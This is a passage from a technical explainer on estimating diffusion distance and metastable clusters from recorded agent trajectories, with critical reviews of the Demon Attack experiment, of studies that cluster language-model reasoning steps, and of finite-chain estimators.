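So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known, but for a real agent we have only a recording. If the agent has a few hundred states and visits each one often, we can estimate p(y|x) by counting how often y follows x. Counting fails for the Demon Attack recording because each state is a list of 512 real numbers, and the same list hardly ever occurs twice. The estimate has to combine evidence from similar states. Sun and colleagues do this by describing every state with a fixed set of features, functions that each turn a state into a number.

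### Random Fourier features

Any list of N features, Φ(x) = (Φ₁(x), …, Φ_N(x)), defines a similarity between two states, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding features. Sun and colleagues choose the features so that this similarity approximates, up to a constant factor, the Gaussian kernel used earlier for the similarity walk, with ε = 2σ².

Rahimi and Recht published a recipe for such features in 2008. It draws N random vectors w_i from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/σ in every coordinate, and N random shifts b_i between 0 and 2π. The features are

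$$\Phi_i(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\,\cos(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Each feature is a wave across the state space with a random direction and wavelength. Two nearby states fall at almost the same point on most waves, so the products of their feature values add up to nearly one. For two distant states, positive and negative products cancel. The kernel estimate is typically off by 0.05 to 0.07 with 200 features and by about 0.02 with 2,000.

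### From features to clusters

The next step is to average the products of present and future features over the n recorded moves:

$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_i(X_1)\,\tilde\Phi_j(X_2) + \Phi_i(X_2)\,\tilde\Phi_j(X_3) + \dots + \Phi_i(X_n)\,\tilde\Phi_j(X_{n+1})}{n}.$$

The estimate uses a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of feature i now and feature j one step later. For a single move, the table of these products is called an outer product. The second list of features, Φ̃, can differ from the first because the method does not assume a reversible chain. The table's size depends only on the number of features, so the computer can build it in one pass and then discard the recording.

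Some features are larger than others or overlap with them, so the table needs normalising. We first replace the features with combinations that are orthogonal (the average product of any two is zero). Let C be the diagonal matrix of their mean squares, ρ_i = ∫π(x)Φ_i(x)²dx, and let C̃ be the matrix of the squared sizes of the destination features, ρ̃_j = ∫Φ̃_j(y)²dy. A singular value decomposition of the normalised table then gives the embedding:

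$$C^{-1/2}\hat P\,\tilde C^{-1/2} = \hat U\hat\Sigma\hat V^{\top}, \qquad \hat\Psi(x) = \big(\Phi(x)^{\top} C^{-1/2}\,\hat U\hat\Sigma\big)_{1,\dots,r}.$$

The subscript means that we keep only the first r coordinates. The whole procedure is short:

```
Input: states X_1, ..., X_(n+1); rank r; number of clusters m
1. Compute the features of every state.
2. Average the outer products of successive feature vectors.
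3. Normalise the table with C and C~.
4. Compute its singular value decomposition.
5. Keep the r largest singular values and compute each state's r coordinates.
6. Run k-means with m clusters on the coordinates.
```

Suppose each of the four states in the two-room chain has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The table then holds the share of all moves that go from each state to every state, including itself. With unlimited data, the entry for staying in (A, left) is 0.686/4, or 0.1715. Every ρ_i is 1/4 and every ρ̃_j is 1, so the normalised table is half the transition matrix. Its singular values are 0.5, 0.48, 0.2 and 0.192, which are also the coordinates of (A, left). The other states differ from it only in the signs of the last three coordinates. A rank of two keeps the first two coordinates. The first is the same for every state, so only the second distinguishes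 states, and it depends only on the room.

In this embedding, the same position in different rooms is 1.03 apart, half the distance of 2.07 that we found earlier. The difference comes from the definition. Sun and colleagues use the unweighted distance over one step,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,z)^2 = \int \big(p(y|x) - p(y|z)\big)^2\,dy,$$

without the factor 1/π(y), which is 4 for every state here. There is no lag t in the formula either. The time between recorded states sets the scale, so a longer view requires pairing states that are further apart. Lee and Wasserman (2008), in *Spectral Connectivity Analysis*, study how to estimate the classical distance, with the weight and with any number of steps, but for a similarity walk on a sample of points.

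Without the weight, a nonlinear change of units for continuous states, such as taking the logarithm of one measurement, can change which states are closest. The weighted distance doesn't have this problem. To use it, we only need to normalise the destination features by their mean squares under π, as we did for the starting features. Sun and colleagues may have done this in their simulations, where they describe building both feature spaces from functions weighted by π.

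### Two assumptions

The guarantees for this method depend on two assumptions. The first is that the transition kernel has low rank:

$$p(y|x) = \sigma_1\,u_1(x)\,v_1(y) + \dots + \sigma_r\,u_r(x)\,v_r(y).$$

Every forecast is then a mixture of only r patterns, v₁ to v_r, which justifies discarding the remaining singular values as noise.

Few real processes satisfy the assumption exactly. A particle in an energy landscape has infinitely many patterns, although the fast ones become negligible at long intervals. The two-room chain has rank four at every lag, but at a lag of ten it behaves almost like a chain of rank two. Its singular values at that lag, relative to the largest, are 1, 0.66, 0.0001 and 0.00007.

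The second assumption is that the features can express the transition kernel exactly, as a weighted sum of products Φ_i(x)Φ̃_j(y). A process that always moves from x to one particular y violates this assumption because its transition density is an infinitely sharp spike, which no finite sum of smooth waves can equal. Smooth features also blur the boundary where a wall abruptly separates two otherwise similar positions, so states on opposite sides can appear to have the same future.

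### What the theorems guarantee

The first three theorems share the error term

$$E_n = \sqrt{\frac{t_{mix}\,\bar\lambda\,\ell}{n}} + \frac{t_{mix}\,K_{max}\,\ell}{3n}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{2\,t_{mix}N}{\delta}.$$

Here t_mix is the mixing time, λ̄ measures how large the features are in their strongest direction, K_max is the largest value of the kernels, and c is a constant that does not depend on the process. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

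| Theorem | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smoothed joint density of successive states | c √r E_n |
| 2 | Distance between any two states | c √(L/(ρ_N ρ̃_N)) (1 + √2 κ) E_n |
| 3 | Transition density, averaged over starting states | c √(r/(ρ_N ρ̃_N)) E_n |

Theorem 1 requires only the low-rank assumption, while the other theorems require both assumptions. It concerns the kernel mean embedding, which is the joint density of successive states blurred by the kernels. Sun and colleagues call the removal of small singular values "reshaping" and compare it with the plain average. For n independent pairs, the plain average has an error of about √(T/n), where T is the total squared size of the features over all N directions. If the features are equally large in every direction, λ̄ is T/N, and reshaping multiplies the leading term by √(r/N). With rank r = 4 and N = 82 features, that factor is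 0.22. The comparison leaves out the mixing time and the logarithm, which appear only in the bound for dependent data.

Theorem 2 covers the worst pair of states, so its bound is more sensitive. L is the maximum sum of squared normalised features. In a chain where each state has its own feature, √(L/(ρ_N ρ̃_N)) is one divided by the long-run share of the rarest state. If the agent visits that state 1% of the time, this factor multiplies the bound by 100. The other factor, κ, is the ratio of the largest singular value to the r-th. For the two-room chain at a lag of ten, κ is 1.5 with a rank of two and about 14,000 with the exact rank of four. Choosing the smaller rank gives much better conditioning but slightly violates the first assumption, so the theorem does not cover it.

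All three bounds fall as n^(-1/2) once the recording is long, because the second part of E_n shrinks faster. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. The theorems treat the normalising matrices as known. In practice C depends on π, so we have to estimate C from the same recording, which adds an error the bounds don't include.

### When the estimated clusters match the ideal ones

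Theorem 4 compares the estimated clusters with the ones that k-means would find if we knew the transition kernel exactly. Call these ideal clusters Ω_i and their average forecasts q_i. Two numbers describe how easy they are to recover:

$$\Delta_1^2 = \min_{k}\min_{l\ne k}\,\pi(\Omega_k)\,\lVert q_l - q_k\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta_2^2 = \sum_i \int_{\Omega_i} \pi(x)\,\lVert p(\cdot|x) - q_i\rVert^2\,dx.$$

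Δ₁ measures the separation between clusters, with small clusters counting as less separated. Δ₂² is the k-means distortion, which measures the spread within clusters. The misclassification rate M sums the fraction of each ideal cluster that ends up in the wrong estimated cluster, so it can be as large as the number of clusters, m.

If Δ₁ > 4Δ₂, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$M \le \frac{16\,\Delta_2^2}{\Delta_1^2} + \varepsilon,$$

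provided that the number of samples is of the order of

$$n \sim \frac{\kappa^2 r\,\bar\lambda\,t_{mix}\,\ell}{\rho_N\tilde\rho_N}\,\max\left\{\frac{1}{(\Delta_1-4\Delta_2)^2},\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon\Delta_1^2},\ \frac{\Delta_2^2}{\varepsilon^2\Delta_1^4}\right\}.$$

More data reduces ε but leaves the first term of the bound alone. The separation condition is the same as requiring that first term to be less than one. We can compute it for the two rooms:

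| Lag | Δ₁ | 4Δ₂ | 16Δ₂²/Δ₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.11 | condition fails |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.00025 | 0.0000003 |
| 100 | 0.012 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At a lag of three, the shares of misplaced states in the two rooms add up to at most 7.5%, plus ε. At a lag of one, the theorem's condition fails, so it gives no guarantee. The rooms are still the best two clusters at that lag, and enough data would reveal them, so a failed condition does not mean that the clusters are wrong. At a lag of 100, the first term is negligible, but the forecasts from the two rooms are almost identical, so the factor 1/(Δ₁ − 4Δ₂)² rises to about 7,000, from 4.5 at a lag of ten.

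The proof assumes that the ideal clusters are unique and that k-means finds the best solution for the estimated coordinates. The usual algorithm can stop at a worse solution, as we saw with the left and right sides of the rooms.

### Strong metastability needs long recordings

Every bound depends on the mixing time through the ratio t_mix/n, so a trajectory of n steps provides roughly as much information as n/t_mix independent observations. This is a problem for a method that looks for metastable sets, because the sets that are hardest to leave also slow mixing the most.

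The mixing time of the two-room chain is 17 steps. If the agent changed rooms with probability 0.002 instead of 0.02, the rooms would be better abstract states, but the mixing time would be 173 steps. A recording of 1,000 steps would contain about two room changes instead of twenty. It might contain none, and then the second room would be missing from the data. Sampling ten times as often over the same stretch of play would not help, because the mixing time would also span ten times as many samples.

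The bounds may overstate how much data is needed. Zhang and Wang (2018), in *Spectral State Compression of Markov Processes*, prove similar bounds for chains with finitely many states and note that nobody knows whether the dependence on mixing time is the best possible. The amount of data needed also depends on what we want to learn. A few crossings can be enough to show that there are two rooms, but they give a poor estimate of how often the agent moves between them. Many short trajectories started in different places would sample each region without waiting for rare crossings, although Sun and colleagues prove their theorems for a single trajectory.

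### The simulations

Sun and colleagues tested the estimator on a particle that moves along a line with four energy wells. They generated 2,000 random Fourier features and made them orthogonal, which left 82, because the others were nearly linear combinations of these. They kept four singular values and compared the reshaped estimate with the plain average at a range of sample sizes. The reshaped estimate had the smaller error at every sample size, and its error fell at approximately the predicted rate of n^(-1/2).

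The clustering test described earlier also used a rank of four, with a million samples at each interval (0.1, 1, 5 and 10 time units). When the number of clusters was varied at an interval of 1, the divisions followed the landscape's metastable sets. With four clusters, as the interval grew, the distance reflected differences within a well less and movement between wells more.

However, the test used a million samples at every interval, so lengthening the interval also lengthened the recording, from 100,000 time units to 10 million. This gave the particle a hundred times as long to switch wells. In a real recording of fixed length, longer intervals would not add any crossings, so part of the improvement could disappear.

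### Objections from the reviewers

Two of the four reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which published their reviews, questioned Sun and colleagues' second assumption. One asked when a process would violate it, and the other considered it strong because it lets a finite set of features represent the kernel exactly, which removes all approximation error. Sun and colleagues replied that they made the assumption for simplicity and could extend the analysis to include this error. The published theorems do not contain that extension, so for a real agent they describe only the error from having too little data, and the choice of features adds an unknown error.

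A related question was how many features are enough. According to the reply, the number should be proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of input dimensions and ε is the accuracy, and using more features did not help in experiments. For 512 dimensions and an accuracy of 0.1, this gives 51,200 features before any constant factor, but the Demon Attack experiment used 200. The rule is meant to control the error for all pairs of states at once, and the typical error is much smaller, but there is little theoretical support for using only 200 features.

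One reviewer also doubted that the results were new, because Löffler and Picard had already estimated transition kernels that are only approximately low-rank, and Theorem 1 had roughly the same rate as earlier results for finite chains. In reply, Sun and colleagues pointed out that Löffler and Picard assume reversibility, which rules out most practical recordings, and that the finite-chain methods do not scale to states described by many numbers. They also considered the guarantees for diffusion distance and for clusters of continuous states to be new. This is a fair defence of Theorems 2 to 4, but a weaker one of the rate in Theorem 1.

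The same reviewer called the comparison with the plain average unfair because the reshaped estimate also used the rank. Sun and colleagues did not respond to this point. The objection is reasonable, since a landscape with four wells has four slow patterns, including the constant one, and the estimator was given a rank of four. Someone with a recording of an agent does not know the right rank in advance.

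A reviewer asked for evidence that real transition kernels have low rank, so Sun and colleagues added a test on New York taxi trips, treating each trip as a move from the pick-up point to the drop-off point. The singular values fell quickly, and the clusters formed cleaner zones than those from a method without a kernel function. The cleaner zones are weak evidence, because the kernel function already treats neighbouring locations as similar. All four reviewers eventually favoured accepting the paper, but the one who had asked about low rank was still not fully convinced.

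### Estimators for finite chains

If the agent has a finite list of states, we don't need features and can work directly on the table of counts. Zhang and Wang compute the singular value decomposition of this table, keep the first r components, set any negative entries to zero and rescale the rest into probabilities. For p states, the average error in a row of the transition matrix is about √(pr/n), compared with √(p²/n) for plain counting, ignoring constants, the mixing time and logarithms. They prove that no estimator can achieve an error below a constant times √(pr/n) on every chain of rank r.

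Their taxi data, about 11 million trips among about 5,000 cells of Manhattan, show the size of the gain. Without the constants, the error formula gives 1.5 for plain counting and 0.05 for an estimate of rank 5, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. The method's five clusters roughly matched the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side, the central business area and two parts of Lower Manhattan. K-means applied directly to the rows of the table gave a less meaningful map. The taxi result is better evidence for spectral clustering than the test with a kernel, because the method's only information about geography came from the trips.

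Zhang and Wang also simulated chains in which half of the states were rare. The estimated frequencies of moves remained accurate, but the estimated transition probabilities from rare states became less accurate because few moves started there. The unweighted forecasts in Sun and colleagues' distance have the same weakness.

The choice of singular vectors affects what kind of clusters the method finds. Left singular vectors describe starting states and group those with the same forecast, as diffusion distance does. Zhang and Wang use the right singular vectors of the frequency table to find lumpable clusters, whose states need only share the same probability of moving to each cluster. Their method works only if movement between clusters dominates the chain. It would recover the two rooms but not the left and right sides, although the chain is lumpable both ways.

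Duan, Ke and Wang (2018), in *State Aggregation Learning from Markov Transition Data*, estimate soft memberships instead. In their model, the agent's current state determines the probability of each of r hidden groups, and the group then determines the probability of each next state. Singular vectors mix the groups, so they do not give these probabilities directly. The paper therefore assumes that each group has an anchor state, which the agent can reach only through that group. After rescaling, the anchor states lie at the corners of a simplex and all other states lie between them, much as in PCCA+, but without assuming reversibility. On taxi data, the ten anchor regions included Times Square and other landmarks. Anchor states are easier to interpret than centroids, but an agent's behaviour may not have any, for instance if the agent can reach every state from several others.

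Sanders, Proutière and Yun (2017), in *Clustering in Block Markov Chains*, ask how long a trajectory must be for clustering to be possible. In a block Markov chain, the current cluster determines the probability of each next cluster, and the agent is equally likely to move to any state in the next cluster except the one it is already in. They derive a lower limit on the number of states any algorithm misclassifies, then reach it with a two-step method. Spectral clustering first divides the states roughly, then a second step moves each state to the cluster that makes the observed trajectory most probable. Lagerweij (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Block Markov Chains*, uses this clustering as the first step of a learning algorithm.

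The block chain model is restrictive because an agent's position within a room would have no effect on its next step, whereas an agent in the two-room chain tends to stay on its side of the room. Sanders and colleagues also keep the ratios between transition probabilities bounded as the number of states grows, which keeps the mixing time short. Their results therefore avoid the main difficulty of strongly metastable behaviour.

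### Later developments

*Estimating the number of clusters of a Block Markov Chain* (2024) later removed the need to know the number of clusters in advance. Its procedure finds the right number with high probability as the number of states grows, provided that the number of recorded steps grows faster. The share of misclassified states is then at most of the order of the number of states divided by the number of steps. For 1,000 states and 100,000 steps, this ratio is 0.01. The earlier analysis, which assumed a known number of clusters, gave a bound larger by a logarithmic factor, which is 4.6 in this example.

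Researchers still use simpler estimators for continuous states. In their 2026 study of clumping particles, Wehlitz and colleagues counted transitions between regions of a diffusion map. Counting is practical there because a few coordinates describe the simulation well, but the number of regions grows too fast with the number of coordinates to do this directly for states described by 512 numbers.

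Another option is to train a neural network to produce the coordinates, as *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) does for a shortest-path distance. For diffusion distance, a trained network could supply the features Φ in place of random waves, with the other steps unchanged. It could learn to represent sharp boundaries that random waves blur, which would make the second assumption more plausible. But the theorems assume the features are fixed before the recording, so they would not apply if the network learned its features from the same data. One could train the network on some games and estimate the transition table from others, but each step would then have fewer room changes, or their equivalent in play, to use.

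## What have clusters shown inside trained networks?

The Demon Attack recording is a direct test of diffusion distance on a learned agent. More recent studies have looked for persistent states in language models while they reason, but they group states with methods other than diffusion distance.

### The Demon Attack experiment

Sun and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on 10 million game frames, saving copies along the way, and recorded the play of the best copy, which scored 150–200% of the human level. The network has three convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, followed by the recorded hidden layer and then six reward estimates, one for each action. The agent repeats each chosen action for four frames before choosing again.

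They embedded the 47,936 recorded steps in three dimensions, using 200 random Fourier features and a lag of 12 frames, or three decisions. They then plotted the raw activity and the embedding separately with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in the plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. Each point is coloured by its value, the network's estimate of future reward. The embedded states look less scattered than the raw ones and form clearer groups with fewer outliers. Sun and colleagues saw the same improvement when they repeated the experiment.

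They also present three pairs of frames that were far apart in raw activity but close after the embedding. In the first pair, the laser is about to destroy a demon and the cannon is moving left. In the second, two new demons are appearing above the cannon while another enemy is even closer. In the third, more targets have yet to appear and the cannon is moving towards the centre, from a different side in each frame. The frames in each pair look different but precede similar events.

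The pairs show that the embedding can bring together moments with similar futures, but not how often it does so. The recording contains about 1.15 billion possible pairs, so even if only one in a million matched this well by chance, there would be more than a thousand to choose from. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether Sun and colleagues had identified the pairs before or after the experiment. They don't explain in the published paper how they chose them.

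The plots are also hard to compare fairly, because t-SNE reduces the raw activity from 512 dimensions to two, but the embedding only from three to two. The embedding's plot might look tidier for that reason alone.

Another reviewer asked why Sun and colleagues had used the last hidden layer. The choice matters because the network computes its six reward estimates as weighted sums of that layer's 512 numbers, plus constants. The layer therefore already contains everything the network uses to predict reward, and nearby points have similar values in both plots. Sun and colleagues argue that a method based on individual images would not identify the paired frames as similar. But the network's value estimates were already similar within each pair before the researchers estimated any transitions. A useful comparison would place the states by their six reward estimates alone. If that also brought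 the pairs together, the transitions might have added little.

The experiment provides even less evidence of metastability. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, short intervals mostly captured fast local movement, and 12 frames last a fraction of a second. The agent is only briefly in a situation where a laser is about to hit a demon. The description of the experiment and its appendix include no k-means clusters, coarse-grained chain, baseline method or prediction test for the game. The "clusters" are groups that a reader can pick out by eye in a plot, and we don't know how long the agent stays in any of them.

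### Reasoning as a trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If we record the model's internal activity as a vector at the end of each sentence, the vectors form a trajectory, much like the recording of the game.

The Markov assumption is harder to defend here. The model can attend to everything it has written, so its activity at the end of one sentence need not determine what comes next. The whole text so far would be enough to serve as the state, but it grows with every word and never repeats, so a state can recur only if it groups different texts together.

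*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes what such groups might look like in a theory where each state is an assertion, such as a sentence or an equation. Easy steps connect assertions with roughly the same meaning into dense clusters. Hard steps lead from one cluster to another with a small probability of order ε. If ε were zero, the clusters would be disconnected, like the two rooms with the door locked. The clusters are metastable in the strict sense, but the theory assumes this from the start.

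Four studies have recorded trained models and grouped their reasoning steps. None of them computes diffusion distance, and their only connection to it is the broader idea that a long trajectory might pass through a few recurring states.

### Persistent regimes in reasoning models

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared four language models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, to versions trained further in reasoning. The models answered questions from three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and a broader test of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro).

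The analysis has two stages. First, a small network learns to compress the activity at the end of each sentence into a short vector z. Its training is contrastive, which means that it pulls neighbouring sentences of an answer together and pushes apart sentences that are far apart in the answer or come from different problems. The second stage fits a switching dynamical system,

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

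where s_t is the current regime and ε_t is random noise. Each regime has its own matrix A and offset b, and a Markov chain governs the switches between regimes.

Of the methods in these studies, the contrastive stage is the closest to diffusion distance. In theory, contrastive training makes the similarity of two sentences reflect how much more often they are neighbours than chance would predict. The coordinates of a diffusion map depend on a similar ratio, p(y|x)/π(y). But the second stage groups sentences by how the vector moves next, using a separate linear rule for each regime. Two sentences at almost the same point can therefore belong to different regimes, whereas k-means would nearly always put them in one cluster.

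Harrasse and colleagues measure persistence as the share of sentences in the same regime as the previous sentence. Their spectral gap is one minus the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the regimes' transition matrix, so a smaller gap means slower mixing. The table gives averages over the four question sets, with the original model first and the reasoning version second.

| Model | Effective number of regimes | Persistence | Spectral gap |
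|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Persistence rose clearly in Llama-8B and moderately in the largest pair, but it hardly changed in the other two. The average spectral gap fell in all four pairs, although it rose slightly for Qwen-14B on two of the question sets. Even a persistence of 0.82 corresponds to an average visit of only five or six sentences, whereas the agent in the two-room chain stays in a room for 50 steps.

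These figures come from the models' final layers, which is awkward because Harrasse and colleagues argue in their appendix that the upcoming output dominates activity there. Including middle layers gives a similar result. Qwen-14B's persistence, for example, falls from 0.80 to 0.79.

They consider their most consistent evidence to be a different measure, the average distance between the rows of the transition matrix and a uniform row, in which every regime is equally likely to come next. This distance rose in all four pairs, but it adds almost no information to the table. If a row gives probability p to staying and less than 1/K to each of the other regimes, its distance from uniform is exactly p − 1/K. Putting the table's averages into this formula reproduces all eight reported values to within 0.02. For Qwen-14B, the distance rose because the reasoning version used more regimes, even though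 its persistence fell.

### How many regimes?

The number of regimes directly affects persistence, since a model with two regimes has fewer ways to switch than a model with six. Harrasse and colleagues used a statistical criterion to set the number for the table, which usually resulted in more regimes for the reasoning versions. When they instead gave both versions five regimes, persistence was higher in the reasoning version for all 12 combinations of the three smaller models and the four question sets.

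The difference can be large enough to reverse the result. For Qwen-14B on SVAMP, persistence fell from 0.81 to 0.75 when the criterion set the number of regimes, but rose from 0.54 to 0.84 when both versions had five regimes.

Fixing the number of regimes at five can also distort the measured persistence. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with too many regimes can split a real one into copies that fit the data equally well. Switching between the copies then lowers the measured persistence. The original Qwen-14B used only about 2.4 regimes on SVAMP, so fitting five may have made it look less persistent than it was.

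### What the controls rule out

Reasoning versions may stay in a regime longer because they solve more problems and correct answers have a steadier structure, but this cannot be the whole explanation. When Harrasse and colleagues repeated the analysis on GSM8K problems that both versions had solved, again with five regimes, the average visit to a regime still rose from 2.2 to 4.7 sentences for Qwen-1.5B and from 2.9 to 8.7 for Qwen-14B.

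Shuffling the sentences within each answer before fitting the regimes cut the average visit to a regime from 8.0 sentences to 3.0 for the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K. The switching system predicted the next vector slightly better than a single linear rule when the sentences were in their real order, but did worse when they were shuffled. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences.

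The gain over a single rule was small, though, at between 0.035 and 0.116 in R² (the share of variation that a model explains) on GSM8K and MATH-500. The gain was smaller for the reasoning version than for the original in all six comparisons, although we might expect it to be larger if reasoning training made the regimes more distinct.

A third control tested whether the contrastive training creates persistence by pulling neighbouring sentences together. Harrasse and colleagues retrained the compressing network on random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same answer. Persistence was still higher in the reasoning version in all 12 comparisons, although only barely for Qwen-14B on MATH-500 (0.66 against 0.65). Persistence in the original Qwen-14B on GSM8K fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so the usual training had added some of it. Changing or removing a statistical prior on the switching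 probabilities had almost no effect.

None of these controls holds the length of the answer fixed. Suppose an answer of 25 sentences moves steadily from the question to the conclusion, and we cut it into five equal stretches. Of its 24 moves, 20 stay within a stretch, which gives a persistence of 0.83. A 10-sentence answer cut the same way has a persistence of only 0.56. Neither answer tends to stay in any stretch, yet shuffling the sentences would destroy the pattern in both. Reasoning models usually write longer answers, so at least part of their higher persistence could come from length alone. Evidence of metastability would also have to show that the activity mixes within a regime faster than it leaves.

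Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning causes persistence by rewarding models for keeping to a coherent strategy. However, three of the reasoning versions learned by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Reward did not shape them directly, though they could have inherited persistence from DeepSeek-R1. When Harrasse and colleagues separately trained Llama-8B on 100,000 such answers, the spectral gap shrank, but persistence fell.

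### Do the regimes affect the answers?

To find out what the regimes represent, Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each GSM8K sentence by its role, such as setting up the problem or checking a result. In the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work, so its regimes reflect something about content. In Qwen-14B, these roles were divided between two regimes.

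Harrasse and colleagues' "state-swap" test keeps the fitted rules but shuffles which rule applies to which regime. Predictions became much worse for every model and question set, especially in later layers. They describe this as a causal intervention, but it changes only the fitted system, not the language model. The test shows that the regimes have different rules, but it can't show that the language model uses them.

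In a second experiment, Harrasse and colleagues changed the original language model's activity as it worked on problems it had failed in all eight earlier attempts. Every 20 tokens, their method finds the regime nearest to the model's current activity, looks up the most likely next regime in the reasoning version, and nudges the activity toward that regime. With the nudges, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of its 50 GSM8K problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46% of its 30. In the other four combinations of model and question set, the models solved between 22% and 33% of the problems.

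The comparison figure is zero for every set only because Harrasse and colleagues selected problems the model had failed. Sampling involves chance, so the model would probably have solved some of these problems in eight more ordinary attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and a 57% chance of at least one success in the next eight without any nudging. They report neither a fresh run without nudges nor one with random nudges of the same size, so the results do not establish how much the regimes contributed.

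The regimes may still be useful for choosing between answers. *PrefixGuard*, a method from the same study, starts four answers and stops each a quarter of the way through its token budget. It scores them partly by how long they spent in regimes associated with failure, continues the best one, and later compares it with fresh attempts. On the same difficult problems, it beat self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common, in 11 of 12 comparisons. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points.

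This is better evidence than the nudging experiment because both methods had a fair chance to succeed. But several of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and the largest, 12.5 points, was measured on only 21 problems. The score also combines the regimes with other measures of the activity, so we can't tell which part helped.

### Markov models of clustered steps

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) fitted a similar switching system to eight models, using about 40,000 moves from one sentence to the next. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, reduced the final-layer activity to 40 dimensions that contained about half of the variation. A single linear rule explained 51% of the variation in the next vector, and a system with four regimes explained 68%. In a separate comparison within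 the same 40 dimensions, the figures were 58% and 74%.

Carson and Reisizadeh compare the regimes to the wells of an energy landscape, but this is an analogy. They chose the number of regimes by sorting the errors of the linear rule into groups, so each group describes a kind of move, not a place like a well. They also discarded small moves between sentences, which makes metastability harder to study because we would expect small moves while a process stays in one well. The trajectories average only about four moves, too few to show long stays.

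A second experiment in the study comes closer to metastability. Carson and Reisizadeh inserted misinformation into about 3,000 longer chains of reasoning, of about 50 sentences each, and repeatedly measured how strongly the model endorsed the false claim. In most chains, the model either stayed close to rejecting the claim or switched sharply to accepting it. A system with three regimes predicted the final outcome 88% of the time for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. Its advantage over simpler methods is uncertain because the paper gives their accuracy as 62–78% in the text but 52–68% in a table.

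The other two studies use k-means. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Yu, Xiong and colleagues asked three small models to number their reasoning steps. They represented each step with 64 numbers, grouped the steps into five clusters and counted the moves between clusters to get a Markov chain. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, they interpreted a Llama model's clusters as roles such as framing the problem, weighing the options and reaching an answer.

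To check the chain, the researchers simulated 10-step sequences and compared each cluster's average position with its average position in real answers. The order of the five clusters matched perfectly in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they fitted the chain to the same kind of sequences it had to reproduce. The average positions could also be far apart, such as 3.9 and 6.5 for the last Llama cluster on SocialIQA.

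There is a more basic problem with the 64 numbers. They are the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over the answer:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + X_t^{\top} X_t,$$

where X_t contains the activity for every token in step t. Adding a matrix of the form XᵀX can never reduce an eigenvalue, so all 64 numbers grow or stay the same with every step. K-means will tend to separate small numbers from large ones, and therefore early steps from late ones. The clusters may largely record how much the model has written. That would explain why they appear in a regular order, whatever the model is doing at each step.

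Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) reused this method in *How Hard Does It Think?*, with seven clusters, three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and six question sets. They added a measure called reasoning energy, which is how much the similarities between a step's tokens change from layer to layer. Incorrect answers tended to have lower energy in certain clusters, often those near the end.

They then tried to detect incorrect answers from the energy, the sequence of clusters and the number of tokens. They measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the combined method scored within 0.02 of the score from the number of tokens alone. It did clearly better for Gemma-3-4B on two sets of mathematics problems, and clearly worse for LLaMA-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions.

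Many of the high scores reflect how often the models were wrong. Phi-4-mini answered only 5% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so a detector that called every answer wrong would score 0.974, the same as the combined method. On GSM8K, where LLaMA-3.2-3B was right 65% of the time, calling every answer wrong would score about 0.52, compared with 0.53 for the combined method.

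## Can metastable clusters help an agent learn?

An agent that explores a building at random may wander one room for a long time before it finds the door. If it could identify groups of states that it rarely leaves, it could learn to move between them and reuse that skill in later tasks. Several methods do this with clusters that the agent finds while exploring, often before it receives any reward.

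Such a skill is an **option**, a course of action that can last many steps. An option has a set of states where the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending it in each state. For example, "go to room B" can start anywhere in room A, follows a route to the door and stops on the other side. The agent chooses options in the same way as single actions, so it may need only a few correct choices to complete a task that takes a hundred moves.

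### Options between clusters

*Automated Spatio-Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Mathew, 2007) finds the clusters with PCCA+, which gives each state a degree of membership in every metastable set. In a test with a random walk on a grid of two rooms, PCCA+ found both, even though one had 60 cells and the other 540. The walk does not depend on rewards or goals, so the same options can serve many tasks in the same building.

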